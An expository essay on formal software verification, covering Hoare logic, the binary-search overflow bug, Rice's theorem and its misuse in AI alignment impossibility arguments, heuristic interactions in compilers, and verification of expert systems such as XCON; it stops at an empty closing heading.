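# Formal verification of large heuristic software and learned systems: what can be proved

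## What a proof about a program states

Formal verification uses logic to prove, in a form that a machine can check, that a program has a stated property. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the subject to three papers: Alan Turing's "Checking a large routine" of 1949, Robert Floyd's "Assigning meanings to programs" of 1967 and C. A. R. Hoare's "An axiomatic basis for computer programming" of 1969. Most programmers instead gain confidence in their code by running it on chosen inputs and looking at the results. Such testing can show that a program is wrong, but it can't rule out a failure on an input that wasn't tried. Meyer, in *Getting a Program Right (7)*, stresses that a verifier never runs the program. It tries to derive from the program's text alone that the property holds for every input.

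### The four parts of a result

Every verification result has a model of the program and of the machine that runs it, a property, a proof, and a trusted base.

The model is a mathematical description of the program. Logic applies only to mathematical objects, so before a proof can start, someone has to define what operations such as "add x and y" or "read element 7 of the array" mean. Some models follow the source code line by line, while others are hand-written sketches of a design. All models leave things out, such as the effects of stray radiation. Most also leave out timing, and some ignore the fact that a computer's integers have a largest value. The proof is about the model, and it applies to the running program only as far as the model matches the program.

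The property comes from a specification, which states precisely what the program must do or must never do. "The list is sorted" is too vague, so Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, replaces it with a condition on a list of integers l: for any two positions i and j, if i < j then l[i] ≤ l[j]. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy this condition, so a complete specification of sorting must also require the output to contain the same elements as the input. Full functional correctness means that the program's behaviour always matches a complete specification of its function. It is a strong property that implies others. For a C program like the operating-system kernel seL4, it implies that there are no buffer overflows (writes past the end of a block of memory). Many projects prove weaker properties. For a login system, in Wayne's example, one could prove only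 that it never crashes and never accepts a wrong password, or also that it locks the account after three wrong attempts.

Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the notation that most later work builds on. P {Q} R means that if the precondition P holds before program Q starts, then the postcondition R holds when Q finishes. It doesn't guarantee that Q finishes, which needs a separate argument. The proof starts from axioms about single instructions and derives the statement about the whole program. A machine can check the proof because each step follows a fixed rule.

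The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what people take it to mean. It includes the specification, because only human judgement can settle whether the specification captures what people wanted. It also includes the model of the hardware and the program that checks the proof. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists, among other things, about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hardware itself, and any device that can write to memory without going through the processor. The proof also assumes that higher-order logic is consistent and that the proof checker judged this particular proof correctly. Someone who wants to trust the seL4 kernel can examine these few items instead of many thousands of lines of code.

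### Safety and liveness

Properties fall into two kinds that need different proofs. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as the program dividing by zero or two processes changing the same record at the same moment. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every request getting a response or the program finishing.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its executions are in the set. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning of an execution has some continuation that satisfies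 it. They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Hoare's statement is a safety property because an execution violates it only by finishing with a wrong answer. Combined with termination, which is a liveness property, it gives total correctness.

The usual proof of a safety property uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the program preserves. If the invariant excludes the bad state, the program never reaches it. A liveness proof needs a quantity that decreases as the program runs and cannot decrease for ever. Testing is also weaker for liveness than for safety, because no finite observation can refute a liveness property. For example, a request that has waited an hour may still get its response. Engineers often set a deadline instead, such as "a response within two seconds", which turns the requirement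 into a safety property. Computer Things, a software newsletter, points out a drawback of safety properties, which is that a system that does nothing satisfies all of them.

### Binary search: a valid proof and a wrong model

Binary search finds a value, the key, in a sorted array. It compares the key with the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. The idea is simple and the details are treacherous. Dasdan (2026), in *Binary Search Variants*, recounts that Jon Bentley set it as an exercise for professional programmers at IBM and Bell Labs, and that after thirty minutes of testing and repair about 90% of them still had bugs. Here is the algorithm for an array a of n elements, numbered from 0:

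```
low = 0;  high = n - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2        (rounded down)
    if a[mid] < key:       low = mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key:  high = mid - 1
    else:                  return mid
return "not found"
```

The loop invariant, in substance the one that Dasdan gives for this version, has these clauses:

- 0 ≤ low ≤ high + 1 ≤ n
- every element before position low is smaller than the key
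- every element after position high is larger than the key

At the start low is 0 and high is n − 1, so there is nothing before low or after high, and the invariant holds. Suppose it holds and the loop runs once more. Since low ≤ high, their average rounded down, mid, satisfies low ≤ mid ≤ high, so it is a valid position in the array. If a[mid] is smaller than the key, then so is everything before it, because the array is sorted, and the invariant still holds after the program moves low to mid + 1. If a[mid] is larger than the key, then so is everything after it, and the invariant still holds after the program moves high to mid − 1. If a[mid] equals the key, the program returns mid.

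When the loop ends without finding the key, low is greater than high. Together with the first clause, this gives low = high + 1, so every position lies either before low or after high, and the key is not in the array. The loop must end because the number of candidates left, high − low + 1, shrinks on every pass and never goes below zero. Meyer's article on the proof in Communications of the ACM calls such a quantity the loop variant.

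This proof is correct for integers of unlimited size. Most programs, however, store an integer in 32 bits, and the largest signed value that fits is 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.5 billion and high is 2 billion, both fit, and so does their average, 1.75 billion, but their sum, 3.5 billion, does not. In Java the sum wraps round to −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648, so the program tries to read an element at a negative position. The proof fails at the step "their average rounded down lies between them", which is true of integers but not of this formula in 32-bit arithmetic.

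*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported the bug after it had sat for about nine years in Java's standard library, in code Bloch had written. Bentley's published version also contained it, although he had proved that version correct and then tested it. Only arrays of roughly a billion elements or more can trigger the bug, and nobody had those in the 1980s. It stops a Java program with an error and has unpredictable consequences in C. Bloch's main remedy is to compute low + (high − low)/2, which is mathematically equal to the original expression but has no intermediate result greater than high. His post also offered a different fix for C, which had to be corrected in 2008 because it still added two signed numbers, and the C standard leaves the result of signed overflow undefined.

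Bentley's proof was valid, but its model of computer arithmetic was wrong. Logicians already knew that this could happen. In 1969 Hoare had warned that computer arithmetic differs from the familiar kind, and had listed three things a machine might do on overflow: stop, return the largest number it can represent, or wrap round. He wrote that a proof using an axiom for one of these need not hold on a machine that does another. Bentley knew of the problem too. Another article by Meyer in Communications of the ACM quotes Bentley's admission that the proof was "still unfinished by some standards", with word overflow among the errors it had not excluded.

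### How the main methods work

A verifier is sound if every program it accepts has the property being checked, and complete if it accepts every program that has the property. Because of undecidability, no fully automatic verifier can be both sound and complete for all programs. Each family of methods therefore gives up at least one of soundness, completeness, full automation and coverage of all programs, and this choice largely determines how much work the user must do.

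A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, is a program in which a person writes a proof and the machine checks each step. It can express almost any property of almost any program. However, Beckert, Denninger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Formal Verification of Complex Software Systems* that it requires a lot of manual effort, since the user may have to define what the programming language means before proving anything about a program written in it, and then has to supply the proof.

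Automatic solvers do much of that work. A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and searches for values that make it true. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that can also contain other types of data, such as numbers and arrays. To verify a program, a tool writes out the formula "the precondition holds and the property fails". If no values satisfy it, the property holds, and any values that do satisfy it are a counterexample. In Hackage's *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch*, a worked example for a Haskell library built on SMT solvers, the solver receives the midpoint formula with 32-bit integers and finds the overflow at low = high = 2,147,483,647, where the formula gives −1. For the corrected formula, it finds no overflow and proves that the value is correct.

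The user still has to write the specification and, for most programs with loops, the invariants. *Loop invariants* (Furia, Meyer and Velder, 2012) describes finding sound and useful invariants as a continuing challenge. The specification also has to state the right property. Dasdan verified 21 implementations of binary search and related functions in Dafny, a language whose verifier uses an SMT solver. Dafny's ordinary integers are unbounded, so Dasdan separately asserts that the midpoint low + (high − low)/2 never exceeds the 32-bit limit of 2,147,483,647. The same assertion about (low + high)/2 would also pass, because the two expressions are equal in unbounded arithmetic. To expose the overflow in low + high, the assertion has to bound that sum before the division.

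Model checking treats the system as a finite set of states and examines every path through them. The user supplies the model and a property, often written in a logic with operators for "always" and "eventually", and the tool checks the property automatically. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so many tools explore executions only up to some bound. A check of binary search on all arrays of up to ten elements would cover every case in that range but miss the overflow, which occurs only with much larger arrays.

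Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with coarse descriptions of them, such as the interval in which a variable lies. If low and high each lie between 0 and 2 billion, their sum lies between 0 and 4 billion, and the tool correctly warns of a possible overflow. For the corrected formula, the same reasoning puts high − low between −2 and 2 billion and the midpoint between −1 and 3 billion. The tool warns again, this time wrongly, because the intervals do not record that low never exceeds high. The method is sound, and it is fast enough for comparatively large programs. It requires little preparation from the user, but somebody has to sort the false alarms from the real ones or choose a finer abstraction, which takes longer to run.

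### Heuristics and learned components

Binary search is a favourable case because its specification fits on one line and the repair changed one expression. Much of the software that people depend on has parts that are harder to specify and repair.

A heuristic is a rule that people use because it usually gives good results, although no one has proved that it always does. A shopper who joins the shortest queue is following one, and will sometimes wait longer because a customer ahead has many items. A web browser that runs short of memory may unload the tabs that its user has left alone the longest, because the user will probably not miss them. A large program can contain thousands of such rules that affect one another.

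A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written rules. For the face recognition that unlocks a phone, for example, engineers adjusted millions of numbers until the network told faces apart well enough on a large collection of photographs, and no line of its code describes what a face is. Beckert and colleagues exclude learned components from their study of verifying complex software, which covers systems up to whole operating systems with their applications.

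Some properties of such systems can be proved. For example, one can prove that the browser never unloads a tab containing a half-written message, whatever rule picks the tab, even though nobody can prove that it picks the tab its user would miss least. The rest of the subject concerns which properties of systems with heuristics and learned components can be proved, and under what assumptions. The binary search example shows why it matters exactly what each theorem covers, which model it is about, and what it depends on.

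## What undecidability rules out and what it leaves open

A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation implies that no fully automatic verifier can be both sound and complete for all programs. People often cite this limit as a reason to give up on proving anything about large programs. The theorem's exact wording determines what it implies for a particular program.

### Rice's theorem and its proof

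The theorem builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. If there were such an algorithm, halts(p, i), which always returned yes or no, someone could write a program D that takes the text of a program p, calls halts(p, p), runs for ever if the answer is yes, and stops if it is no. When D is run on its own text, it runs for ever if halts returns yes and stops if halts returns no. The answer is wrong in both cases, so halts cannot exist.

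Rice extended this result from stopping to properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. Sorting every list is such a property, but having fewer than 100 lines is not, because it concerns the program's text and can be checked by counting. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Rice's theorem states that, for every non-trivial property of this kind, no algorithm can always stop and correctly answer whether an arbitrary program has it.

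To see why, suppose that an algorithm, sorts(q), could tell whether any program q sorts every list. To find out whether p stops on i, write this new program:

```
T(list):
    run p on i, and ignore the result
    return sort(list)
```

If p stops on i, T sorts its list. Otherwise, T never reaches the second line, which does the sorting. So sorts(T) returns yes exactly when p stops on i, which would solve the halting problem without running T.

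The same construction works for any non-trivial property. If the program that runs for ever on every input lacks the property, we replace sort with a program that has it. If it has the property, we replace sort with a program that lacks it and reverse the answer. Actions a program takes while running, such as deleting a file, are not outputs, but a similar construction covers them, using a program that runs p on i and then deletes the file.

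When a program must never perform a forbidden action, violations are easier to confirm than compliance. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, points out that running a program for long enough will reveal any violation, so an algorithm can eventually confirm every program that violates the rule. No algorithm can confirm every program that follows it. The liveness requirement that a program eventually answer every request is harder to check, because no algorithm can confirm all the programs that meet it and none can confirm all those that fail it.

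### From all programs to one program

A common argument applies these results to a particular system:

1. No algorithm decides, for every program, whether it has the property.
2. This system is a program.
3. So nobody can verify that this system has the property.

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) conclude that "perfect alignment of agentic AI systems is mathematically unattainable", where alignment means acting in line with human values. They start from the halting problem and from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent, mechanically checkable set of axioms for arithmetic settles every statement about whole numbers.

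Both premises of the argument are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The first premise is that no single algorithm can handle all programs, and a particular program may still have a proof. By the same reasoning, nobody could prove 2 + 2 = 4, because it is a statement of arithmetic and no algorithm decides all of those. A single program can't be undecidable in Turing's sense, because either the algorithm that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" gives the right answer about it. The remaining task is to prove which one does, and people have done this for the seL4 kernel.

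Developers can also write a program so that it is easy to prove correct, rather than devising a proof for a finished program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, use Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model always passes a given test of its outputs. They note that developers can instead start with a finite set of operations proved to have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. One of their designs adds a filter to a model that is known to always halt. The filter tests each output and replaces any that fails with one that passes, so the combined system passes the test on every input, whatever the model computes. The combined system takes longer to run and gives some useless answers, and somebody still has to write the test.

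A third option is a checker that is sound but incomplete. The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel, one of Pérez-Acle's examples, accepts a kernel extension only if it can prove the extension safe. It also rejects some safe extensions, which their programmers then have to rewrite in a form it accepts. In proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program also supplies the proof, so the recipient only has to check the proof.

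Every sound checker fails to certify some safe program, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one. The program, q, searches for a certificate from the checker that q is safe, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, q would be unsafe, so a sound checker never issues one. The search therefore never succeeds and q never performs the action, so q is safe even though the checker cannot certify it. The program is only a fixed amount longer than the checker.

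Ordinary programs are not written to defeat a checker. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each for 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, and running each for 128 steps missed none. These error counts exclude programs that the simulation could not classify as safe or unsafe, which probably include the hard cases, and random instruction sequences are not much like large software such as a browser. Still, the experiment shows that most small programs are far easier to check than the theoretical worst case.

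Some short programs are hard to verify for a different reason. One of Pérez-Acle's checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since the eighteenth century, is true. Showing that ordinary software doesn't crash rarely requires solving an open problem in number theory.

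### Finite systems and the number of states

Turing's and Rice's results assume unlimited memory. A real computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it runs for more steps than that without input, it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. An algorithm could therefore decide any question about its behaviour by going through all the states, and the remaining obstacle is the number of states.

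A system of n components, each with k possible states, has up to k^n joint states. With 20 components of 10 states each, that is up to 10^20 joint states, and a computer that examined a billion of them per second would need about 3,200 years. Adding one more component would raise that to about 32,000 years. Engineers call this growth state explosion. The number of paths through a program can also grow exponentially with the number of branches. *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (Symons and Horner, 2019) gives the example of a 1,000-line program with a two-way branch every ten lines, which has 2^100, or about 10^30, paths.

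Neural networks of fixed size are finite too. Melo and colleagues note that trying all 2^L inputs would settle whether a network with L bits of input always passes a test. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, the number of inputs has 1,889 digits. Better methods exist, but the problem is NP-complete for common networks, so no known method is fast in every case.

No method could be fast on all finite systems. Pérez-Acle proves this for checkers that are always right about whether a program performs a forbidden action within T steps. Any such checker must, on some program, take roughly as long as running that program for T steps. The proof again uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*,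 accepts that an algorithm can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, but adds that the problem is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with input size.

These are worst cases, and engineered systems usually have structure that a tool can use. Suppose the 20 components share a record, and no two of them may write to it at once. A lock protects the record. A component may start writing only when the lock is free. It takes the lock as it starts and releases it when it finishes.

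Abstraction keeps only the facts that matter to the property. In this example, those facts are whether the lock is free and whether there are zero, one, or more than one writers, which gives six abstract states. The system starts with the lock free and no writers. It can only move from there to "lock taken, one writer" and back, so the abstract system never has two writers. Every step of the real system either matches an abstract step or changes none of these facts, so the real system never has two writers either. The proof doesn't depend on how the system chooses which component writes next, so any heuristic can make that choice. If the abstraction left out the lock, the tool would raise a false alarm.

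Symbolic methods keep the detail but describe whole sets of states with formulas. If component 7 has ten states, one of which is "writing", then the formula "component 7 is not writing" covers nine-tenths of the joint states. A symbolic model checker starts with a formula for the initial states and repeatedly computes a formula for the states reachable in one more step, until it finds no new states. Alternatively, the user proposes an invariant, and a solver checks that the initial states satisfy it and that no single step breaks it. Symons and Horner report that model checkers have verified hardware circuits with at least 10^50 states. However, the formulas can grow exponentially, and then the tool runs out of time or memory.

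### Impossibility claims about AI

Several recent papers derive limits on AI from the same mathematics. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) encodes each instance of AI behaviour as a string x, which contains an input, the system's output and a policy. The complexity of the instance is the Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x. A short program can print a million zeros, but almost certainly not the results of a million coin tosses. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. The verifier is a formal theory that proves only true statements, and a program can list its proofs.

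Hasan's theorem is that, for all sufficiently large n, such a theory proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". If it did prove one, a program could list the theory's proofs until it found a statement of this form for that n, then print the x in it. The program consists of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes about log n bits to write. So x would have a description much shorter than n bits, which contradicts K(x) > n.

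Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant instances above a given complexity. This does not follow, because the theorem is about proving two claims together, that x complies, P(x), and that x is complex, K(x) > n, and the obstacle is the second claim. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a theory of this kind cannot prove K(x) > n for large n, whatever the policy. A verifier only has to prove P(x). Suppose the policy is that a car's commanded speed must not exceed the limit given in its input. A checker that compares the two numbers can certify every compliant instance, even if the rest of the input is camera noise of enormous complexity. If compliance with a policy can depend on an undecidable question, some compliant instances do lack a proof, but the halting problem already explains that. Hasan also recommends attaching to each instance a proof that it complies.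 If his conclusion were right, this would be impossible for the instances it describes, unless the proof came from a different theory.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that a safe and trusted AI system cannot be an artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define the terms as follows:

- A system is safe if it never gives a false answer, though it may answer "don't know".
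- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an AGI if, for every problem that a human can provably solve, it has some chance above zero of solving it.

The simplest version of Panigrahy and Sharan's proof takes a system A that always stops and uses no randomness. Let G be a program that runs A on the question of whether G always stops, then runs for ever if A outputs "yes" and stops otherwise. A "yes" would be false, so a safe A never outputs it, and G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can therefore prove that G stops, but A cannot output that answer. Adding the premise "A is safe" to A doesn't help, because that creates a new system, for which one can build a new G. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding routes through finite graphs, and for a weaker kind of safety in which A's probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the truth.

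The proof is correct, but its consequences are narrow. It limits what A can establish about other programs, not what people can prove about A, and it applies even when people trust A because they have a mathematical proof that A is safe. "Safe" here means that A never gives a false answer, so A can be safe in this sense and still be harmful. The definition of AGI is also very demanding, because a system that solved every problem anyone ever needed solved, and failed only on G, would not qualify. Panigrahy and Sharan call the result worst-case and say that looser definitions of safety, trust and AGI may be compatible.

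Gumbau Mezquita considers systems that rewrite themselves. Under certain conditions on the update rule, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next update will preserve its safety status. This is Rice's theorem applied to the property "has the same status after the update". Gumbau Mezquita infers that a system can have a lasting certificate of safety only if it has stopped changing what it computes. This inference has the same flaw as the common argument, because the lack of an algorithm that works for every program doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one. For example, if every update to a system leaves the filter of Melo and colleagues in place, and the model inside always finishes, the outputs will pass the filter's test after every update, however much the model changes.

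### How much of the difficulty is necessary

Symons and Horner claim more broadly that nobody could completely verify any software that has to implement arithmetic, even if the halting problem were solvable. The axioms of arithmetic are true of the ordinary whole numbers and also of infinitely many other structures, some of which contain "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. They argue that a verifier has to compare the program with each of these structures, and since each comparison takes time, the work never ends. But a proof can cover all its cases at once. The proof of binary search covers infinitely many arrays in a few lines, and a statement derived from the axioms of arithmetic is true in every structure that satisfies them. The argument therefore adds no barrier beyond those of Turing and Rice.

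Every sound automatic checker for a general-purpose language fails to accept some correct programs, and every exact method is slow on some finite ones. Undecidability also limits what software can do, which is one reason large programs contain heuristics. For example, a compiler tries to remove code that can never run. Finding all such code would require solving the halting problem, so compiler writers use rules that find much of it. They can still prove that the compiler never removes code that can run, because this doesn't depend on finding all the code that can't.

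The seL4 kernel has a proof of functional correctness, and no web browser does. Rice's theorem doesn't explain this difference, because it implies nothing about any single program. The explanation must lie in things that vary between programs: the amount of code, how many facts a property depends on, how much work people are willing to do, and whether anyone can state what correct behaviour is.

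## Why interacting heuristics are hard to specify

A sorting routine is correct if its output is in order and has the same elements as the input. This specification doesn't depend on how the routine works, so it can be used to find errors in any sorting routine.

Many heuristics have no specification that could be proved for every input. A compiler, for example, has to decide when to inline a function, which means replacing a call to the function with a copy of its code. Inlining saves the time the call takes, but it usually makes the program longer. If a compiler inlines every function of up to 50 instructions, often the only reason for choosing 50 over 60 is that it worked well on the programs the developers cared about. Nobody can prove that for every input, because it refers to a particular collection of programs and to somebody's judgement of the results.

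### Three kinds of heuristic

Heuristics differ in how much of their task people can specify without referring to the code.

When a compiler inlines functions, correctness is fully specified: the compiled program must behave as the source code prescribes. The heuristic affects only quality. If the compiler copies functions correctly, a poor choice of which ones to copy can make the program slow or large, but not incorrect. A SAT solver's rule for choosing the next variable to try is similar. A bad choice wastes time, but anyone can check a solution by putting its values into the formula.

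We can only partly specify what it means for a program that draws up school timetables to be correct. No teacher can be in two rooms at once, and every class must get its hours of mathematics. A timetable can meet these conditions and still be useless, for example if it gives six-year-olds all their mathematics on Friday afternoon. Someone can add a condition to exclude this, but it is hard to know when the list of conditions is complete.

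For a rule that ranks search results, often the only available definition of the task is the rule's own output. Some people who search for "jaguar" want the animal and others want the car, and the pages don't determine which should come first. The developers could write down their scoring formula and prove that the code computes it. This would catch coding errors but would not show that the ranking is good, since code that ranked pages alphabetically could be verified the same way. They could also ask people to rate results, but those ratings cover only a sample of searches.

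Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, drew a related distinction between the requirements on a single system. Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, summarises it as follows:

- Service requirements cover such things as input formats and processing speed. Developers can specify them as precisely as for any other software.
- Minimum competency requirements state what the system must always do and must never do. They can be precise even when nobody can define the best answer, and Preece compares them to safety properties.
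- Desired competency requirements concern how good the answers should be. Rushby suggests comparing the answers with a detailed model of the subject, such as a simulation of an electrical device, or with human experts if there is no such model.

Most large systems have requirements of all these types, so it is rarely useful to ask whether a whole system "has a specification".

### How heuristics interact

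A compiler improves code in a series of passes, and each pass works on the output of the one before it. Consider an invented compiler with these passes, in this order:

1. Clean-up removes instructions that have no effect.
2. Inlining copies in any function of at most 50 instructions.
3. Unrolling repeats the body of a loop four times, so that the program spends less time checking whether to go round again. It skips loops whose body has more than 100 instructions.

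Suppose a loop body has 60 instructions, one of which calls a function f that has 52. Since f is too long to inline, the loop body stays short enough for the compiler to unroll. A developer then improves the clean-up pass so that it removes another three useless instructions from f. The compiler now inlines the remaining 49, and the loop body grows to 59 + 49 = 108 instructions, which is too long to unroll. The program may run more slowly as a result, although every pass works as designed and nobody changed the inlining or unrolling rules.

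The order of the passes matters too. If unrolling came before inlining, the compiler would make four copies of the loop body, with 240 instructions in total, and then inline f in each copy, for a total of 432. The resulting code might run faster than either of the other results, or it might be too large for the processor's small, fast instruction memory. Ten passes can run in 3,628,800 orders, even if each runs only once.

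The number of combinations grows quickly even when the order is fixed. With 30 heuristics that can each be on or off, there are 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs and 2^30 (about 1.07 billion) combinations. Developers could test all the pairs, but they might miss effects like the one above, which needs clean-up, inlining and unrolling together. Testing every combination on a single program, at one second each, would take about 34 years.

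A proof doesn't have to go through the combinations one by one if some invariant holds in all of them, but it is hard to find one that is both true and useful. For example, "every loop body has at most 100 instructions when unrolling starts" would guarantee that the compiler unrolls every loop, but it is false because inlining can make a loop longer. An exception could cover loops that contain inlined functions, but whether the compiler inlines a function depends on clean-up, and other heuristics would need exceptions of their own. Eventually the invariant would describe the passes in about as much detail as their code does. A weaker invariant, such as "every loop body has finitely many instructions", holds in every combination but doesn't help to prove anything about speed.

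Some useful invariants still hold when heuristics interact. If every compiler pass preserves the meaning of any program it receives, then so does any selection of passes in any order. The same argument fails for speed, because a pass that speeds up most programs can slow down others. So for heuristics like inlining, interaction mainly prevents proofs about quality. It can also prevent proofs of correctness when one rule relies on a fact that another rule can change.

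### XCON and constant change

Developers keep adjusting heuristics as they meet new cases, and each adjustment can break an invariant that another part of the program relies on. A well-documented example is XCON, originally called R1, which configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose from many options, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. For each order, XCON added any missing components and drew diagrams of how the parts, typically about 90, fitted together. DEC's factories used it regularly from January 1980.

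XCON was an expert system, a program that stores the knowledge of human experts as explicit rules. One rule was roughly that if the program had chosen a certain type of module and a suitable unit had enough free slots for it, the program should next check for panel space. If several rules applied at once, the program gave priority to the most specific one.

McDermott, who wrote the first version of XCON at Carnegie Mellon University, describes in *The Formative Years* how its rules accumulated. The April 1979 prototype had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. By September it had about 750, so the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task. A rewrite cut the number to about 500, and corrections and new functions raised it to about 850 by the end of 1980. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*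 (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that the total eventually reached 6,200 and that about half of the rules changed every year. Wright (1993) reports a similar DEC estimate, that 40 to 50% of the product knowledge changed each year, but cites Bachant for it, so the two figures are probably not independent.

A set of 6,200 rules contains about 19.2 million pairs. If half the rules change in a year, about three-quarters of those pairs contain at least one changed rule. The rules in most pairs probably interacted little, because McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask. Still, anyone updating a proof about the whole rule base would have to show which pairs could be ignored.

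McDermott also reports that two major new functions needed almost no changes to the existing rules, which is evidence that change was easier than this suggests. But a rule can have a different effect even if nobody edits it. When someone adds a more specific rule, the program applies that one first, and it may change the situation so that the older rule no longer applies. A proof that relied on the older rule acting in that situation would then fail. In 1987 XCON still performed satisfactorily, but Soloway and colleagues reported that it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language. The problem extends beyond expert systems. In 2023 Beckert and colleagues recommended more research on robustness to change, among other topics.

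It was also hard to say what a correct configuration was. DEC originally wanted the program to configure at least 75% of orders correctly. In late 1979, six experts tested it by examining its output for 50 orders, spending eight hours on the first order alone. They found 12 mistakes. Ten concerned finer details than DEC's human configurers normally worked out, so existing human practice would not have served as a specification for them. Once the program was in use, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders between May and December 1980. In roughly a fifth of those cases, nothing was wrong and the person reporting the problem was confused.

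Even a requirement that everyone had agreed on did not match what the factory needed. One of the main reasons for building the program was to complete incomplete orders, which were about 20% of the total. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that completing them made the program less useful. When an order was incomplete, the factory assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so it needed a diagram of the parts actually ordered. The developers changed the program to configure such orders a second time, leaving out the components that lacked something they needed. A 1979 proof that the program completed every order could have been valid, and the factory would still have had the wrong diagrams.

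### What the rule checkers could prove

While XCON was growing, other researchers built tools that searched rule bases for logical faults. Preece traces them to a 1982 program for ONCOCIN, an expert system that gave advice on cancer treatment. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, describe that program. Together, the later tools looked for several kinds of fault:

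- Conflict: the rules can reach conclusions that exclude each other. If one rule classes teaching assistants as staff, another classes enrolled teaching assistants as students, and nobody can be both, the rules conflict.
- Redundancy: removing a rule changes no conclusion. If professors have PhDs and people with PhDs are graduates, a separate rule that professors are graduates adds nothing.
- Unreachable rules: no permitted input ever satisfies the rule's conditions.
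- Circularity: a conclusion depends on itself.
- Gaps: for some permitted input, the rules reach no conclusion where they should reach one.

KB-Reducer, a tool first developed at AT&T Bell Labs, found the minimal combinations of inputs that led to each conclusion. Suppose a or b implies p, c implies q, and p and q together imply r. Then r follows from a and c, or from b and c. If d implies a conclusion that excludes r, the tool would check whether a, c and d could occur together, and whether b, c and d could. This check covered every possible input, so it was a proof within the tool's assumptions.

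In the worst case, n inputs give 3^n combinations, because each input can be present, negated or absent. For 25 inputs that is about 847 billion. In practice, KB-Reducer checked a knowledge base of 570 rules in ten hours of computer time and generated only 35,000 combinations. Boeing used a later version on seven of its systems, where it found various faults and never met the worst case.

In *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, Preece and Shinghal applied another tool, COVER, to five rule bases whose developers had already tested and delivered them. It found many anomalies, a large share of which were errors. In a NASA system for diagnosing faults, one rule required two settings that could not occur together, because its author had written "off" instead of "on". In a British system for planning health care, one rule was redundant because the developers had introduced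 the idea of an irrelevant assessment without fully updating the older rules.

Other reports were false alarms, often because COVER ignored the order in which rules ran. A Bell Canada system had one rule for when four alarm lamps were lit and another for when three of those four were lit. With all four lit, both rules applied, and COVER reported an overlap. The system always tried the four-lamp rule first, so it gave the right advice, but this depended on the order of the rules in the file. Adding "and the fourth lamp is not lit" to the other rule would have made the dependence explicit. The developers left the rules as they were because the extra conditions would have made them more complex.

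XCON also relied on preferring some rules over others. McDermott's team had rewritten it in OPS5, and Preece singles out languages like OPS5 as encouraging a step-by-step style of programming that rule-checking tools handle poorly. One such tool, KB-Reducer, assumed that a rule could act whenever its conditions were met, whatever other rules applied.

None of these checks could establish that a system's advice was good. A medical rule base that passes all of them would still pass if someone swapped the names of two drugs in every recommendation, as long as no declared constraint mentioned either drug, because the checks only compare terms and use no medical knowledge. Even detecting a conflict can require facts that people supply. A tool can detect from the terms alone that "male" and "not male" exclude each other, but someone has to declare that "male" and "pregnant" do.

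Researchers also tried to prove invariants of rule bases, using methods that accounted for the order in which rules acted. According to Preece, by the early 1990s most of these attempts had covered only toy problems, such as noughts and crosses or packing a supermarket bag, and even those took a lot of work. The exception was an IBM project that succeeded on an industrial scale. Preece considers the difficulty of obtaining formal requirements a serious obstacle to the whole approach.

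### Could developers simply write the specification?

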